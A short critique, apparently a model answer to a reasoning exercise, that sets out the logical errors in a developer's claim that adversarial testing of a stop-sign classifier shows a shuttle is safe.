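
The first error in the argument is the inference at "therefore". The attack shows only that robust accuracy on these photographs is at most 96.9%, but the developer has presented that upper limit as the true figure. If a verifier could prove only 400 of the photographs robust, the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 96.9%. In the same sentence, the developer also generalizes from changes of 2 brightness levels to adversarial attacks in general, including stickers, which the test did not cover.

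The next sentence treats the result of a worst-case search as a rate in ordinary use. The classifier read all 1,000 photographs correctly before the attack, so 96.9% is little evidence of how it performs in daylight, and in fog it could do much worse. Even if the figure were right, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a shuttle that ran every stop sign its classifier misread would run up to 31 in every 1,000, more than thirty times what the claim allows. To conclude that the shuttle is safe, the developer needs evidence about the whole vehicle, which this version leaves out.
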